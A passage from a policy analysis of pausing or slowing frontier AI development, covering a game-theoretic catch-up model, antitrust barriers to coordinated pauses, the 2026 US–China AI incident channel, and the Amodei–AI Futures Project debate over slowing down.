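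A leader can make itself harder to catch. In Gan's model, the follower normally catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate at which methods spread lengthens that to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Better security at American laboratories might therefore delay a follower longer than tighter limits on chips would, although Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

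Tolerating small breaches of an AI pause is also riskier than tolerating small breaches of the nuclear test pause was in 1958. Eisenhower could ignore two Soviet tests because they hardly changed the military balance, but a small training run might be either a harmless experiment or the start of an attempt to pull ahead.

### May the companies agree to stop?

Many pauses ended because someone with authority over the participants objected. The American president opposes slowing AI down, and courts could punish American AI companies for agreeing to do it.

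On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI, four subscribers sued those companies and Anthropic in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the statement that AI employees signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

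The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, because rivals can behave alike without one. None of the four companies stopped work in response to Amodei's call, and a security incident prompted OpenAI's halt later that month. But the lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers might advise against promising a competitor anything.

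Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out what such a promise might contain in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends on which one the developers choose:

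| Version | How the developers are bound | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to one another to pause in set conditions | High, because rivals are agreeing to produce less |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all agree to pause if any fails | Still considerable, because a go-between does not stop it being an agreement |
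| Legal requirement | A law that makes them test and pause | Low, because the government has made the decision |

The voluntary version is the safest legally but the least reliable, since any developer can leave it without breaking a promise. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named competition law as an obstacle. An agreement only on testing methods, with each developer deciding what to do with the results, would be legally safer than a joint pause but would restrain developers less.

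Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether AI companies need special treatment to slow down together, and almost none wanted Congress to pass an exemption. Most thought courts could weigh genuine safety cooperation under existing law, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan.

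One expert objected that the authorities should not trade competition for safety, and doubted whether the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' society allows it. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". A letter about a specific plan would address part of this criticism, because the authorities could approve shared safety tests without approving anything else. But the letter would not bind a court hearing a case like the subscribers', and it would do nothing about companies in China.

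### An agreed end

AI has no equivalent of the conference that the biologists of 1974 were waiting for. Anthropic's pretraining delay may end in January 2027, but no new rules have to be ready by then. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. Nobody has the job of deciding when those conditions are met, which was also a weakness of the 2015 statement on edited embryos.

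A fixed end date could help more than the theory of the last round suggests. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to overtake a halted leader, so it could not secretly do so during a shorter pause, even without monitoring. After a year of restraint, catching up would still take 8.6 months, so the two countries could renew the pause for slightly less than that. Each renewal would have to be shorter than the last. An end date would not protect the follower in this way, because a leader that cheated would extend its lead from the first day.

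The pause in Plan A would have a definite end. The United States and China would make their agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035, when AI matched top human experts, until 2040. Five years is far longer than cooperation lasts in any version of Gan's example, so the two countries would need cheap monitoring, limits on chips or a shared safety programme from the start.

### What the US–China hotline does

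Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk. During President Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

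The channel is meant to let each government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had proposed a "notification mechanism" before the summit, compared AI to any other activity that crosses borders and said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

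Important details were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments had to report, or what either should do after a warning. The White House's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version refers to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November, but on 17 November neither government had announced a date.

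Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A working hotline would reduce that danger, and during a pause it would let a government explain an accident before its rival treated it as a breach. It would not reveal a deliberate breach, because it carries only what each government chooses to report. Nor would it limit training or provide for inspections. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline shortly before the partial test ban of 1963, but by then they had been negotiating about tests for almost five years. Washington and Beijing have not publicly begun negotiating limits on AI.

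### Slow down, stop or carry on

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the United States to slow down while it is still ahead, negotiate with China on safety, and keep its export controls so that it does not lose its lead.

Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

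Past one-sided halts give this plan mixed support. Gorbachev quickly matched Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, though withdrawal suited both governments anyway. The Reagan administration never joined Gorbachev's earlier halt to nuclear testing. An American pause would show whether China would pause too, but if it did not, the United States would have lost part of its lead.

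Gan's figures support Amodei's wish to use the lead for safety only if the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent for a pause by both. If the first to finish can't make the other's AI safe, the risk after the leader's pause is 94 per cent.

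The same model gives a worse result for a waiting period, one of Amodei's methods. A waiting period roughly amounts to making researchers use older AI models, which raises the risk from 80 to 87 per cent if the follower keeps racing. This slows the leader most in the last stage, when AI models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. Holding research to 5 per cent of computing power and giving 25 per cent to safety lowers the risk to 41 per cent, partly because the leader does much more safety research. That approach is closer to the limits on computing power that the AI Futures Project prefers.

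Other critics distrust the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening the public to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed a Californian safety law whose main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That is a good reply about one law, but a pause might still favour the companies already in front, just as cigarette makers benefited from the advertising ban that Congress imposed on them.

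Whether a freeze would entrench the largest companies depends on what it froze. If every developer had to stop at its present level, as both countries do in Gan's game, the leaders would keep their advantage for as long as the pause lasted. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would instead let companies below it catch up. The leaders have more reason to want the first kind of rule and their rivals the second, so they could agree that a pause was necessary but not on its terms.

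The most common objection is that China will not stop. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argues that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank notes that in September 2025, a month before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a reason to expect Chinese companies to continue if they are free to, but it is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop as well. No American government has yet made that offer.
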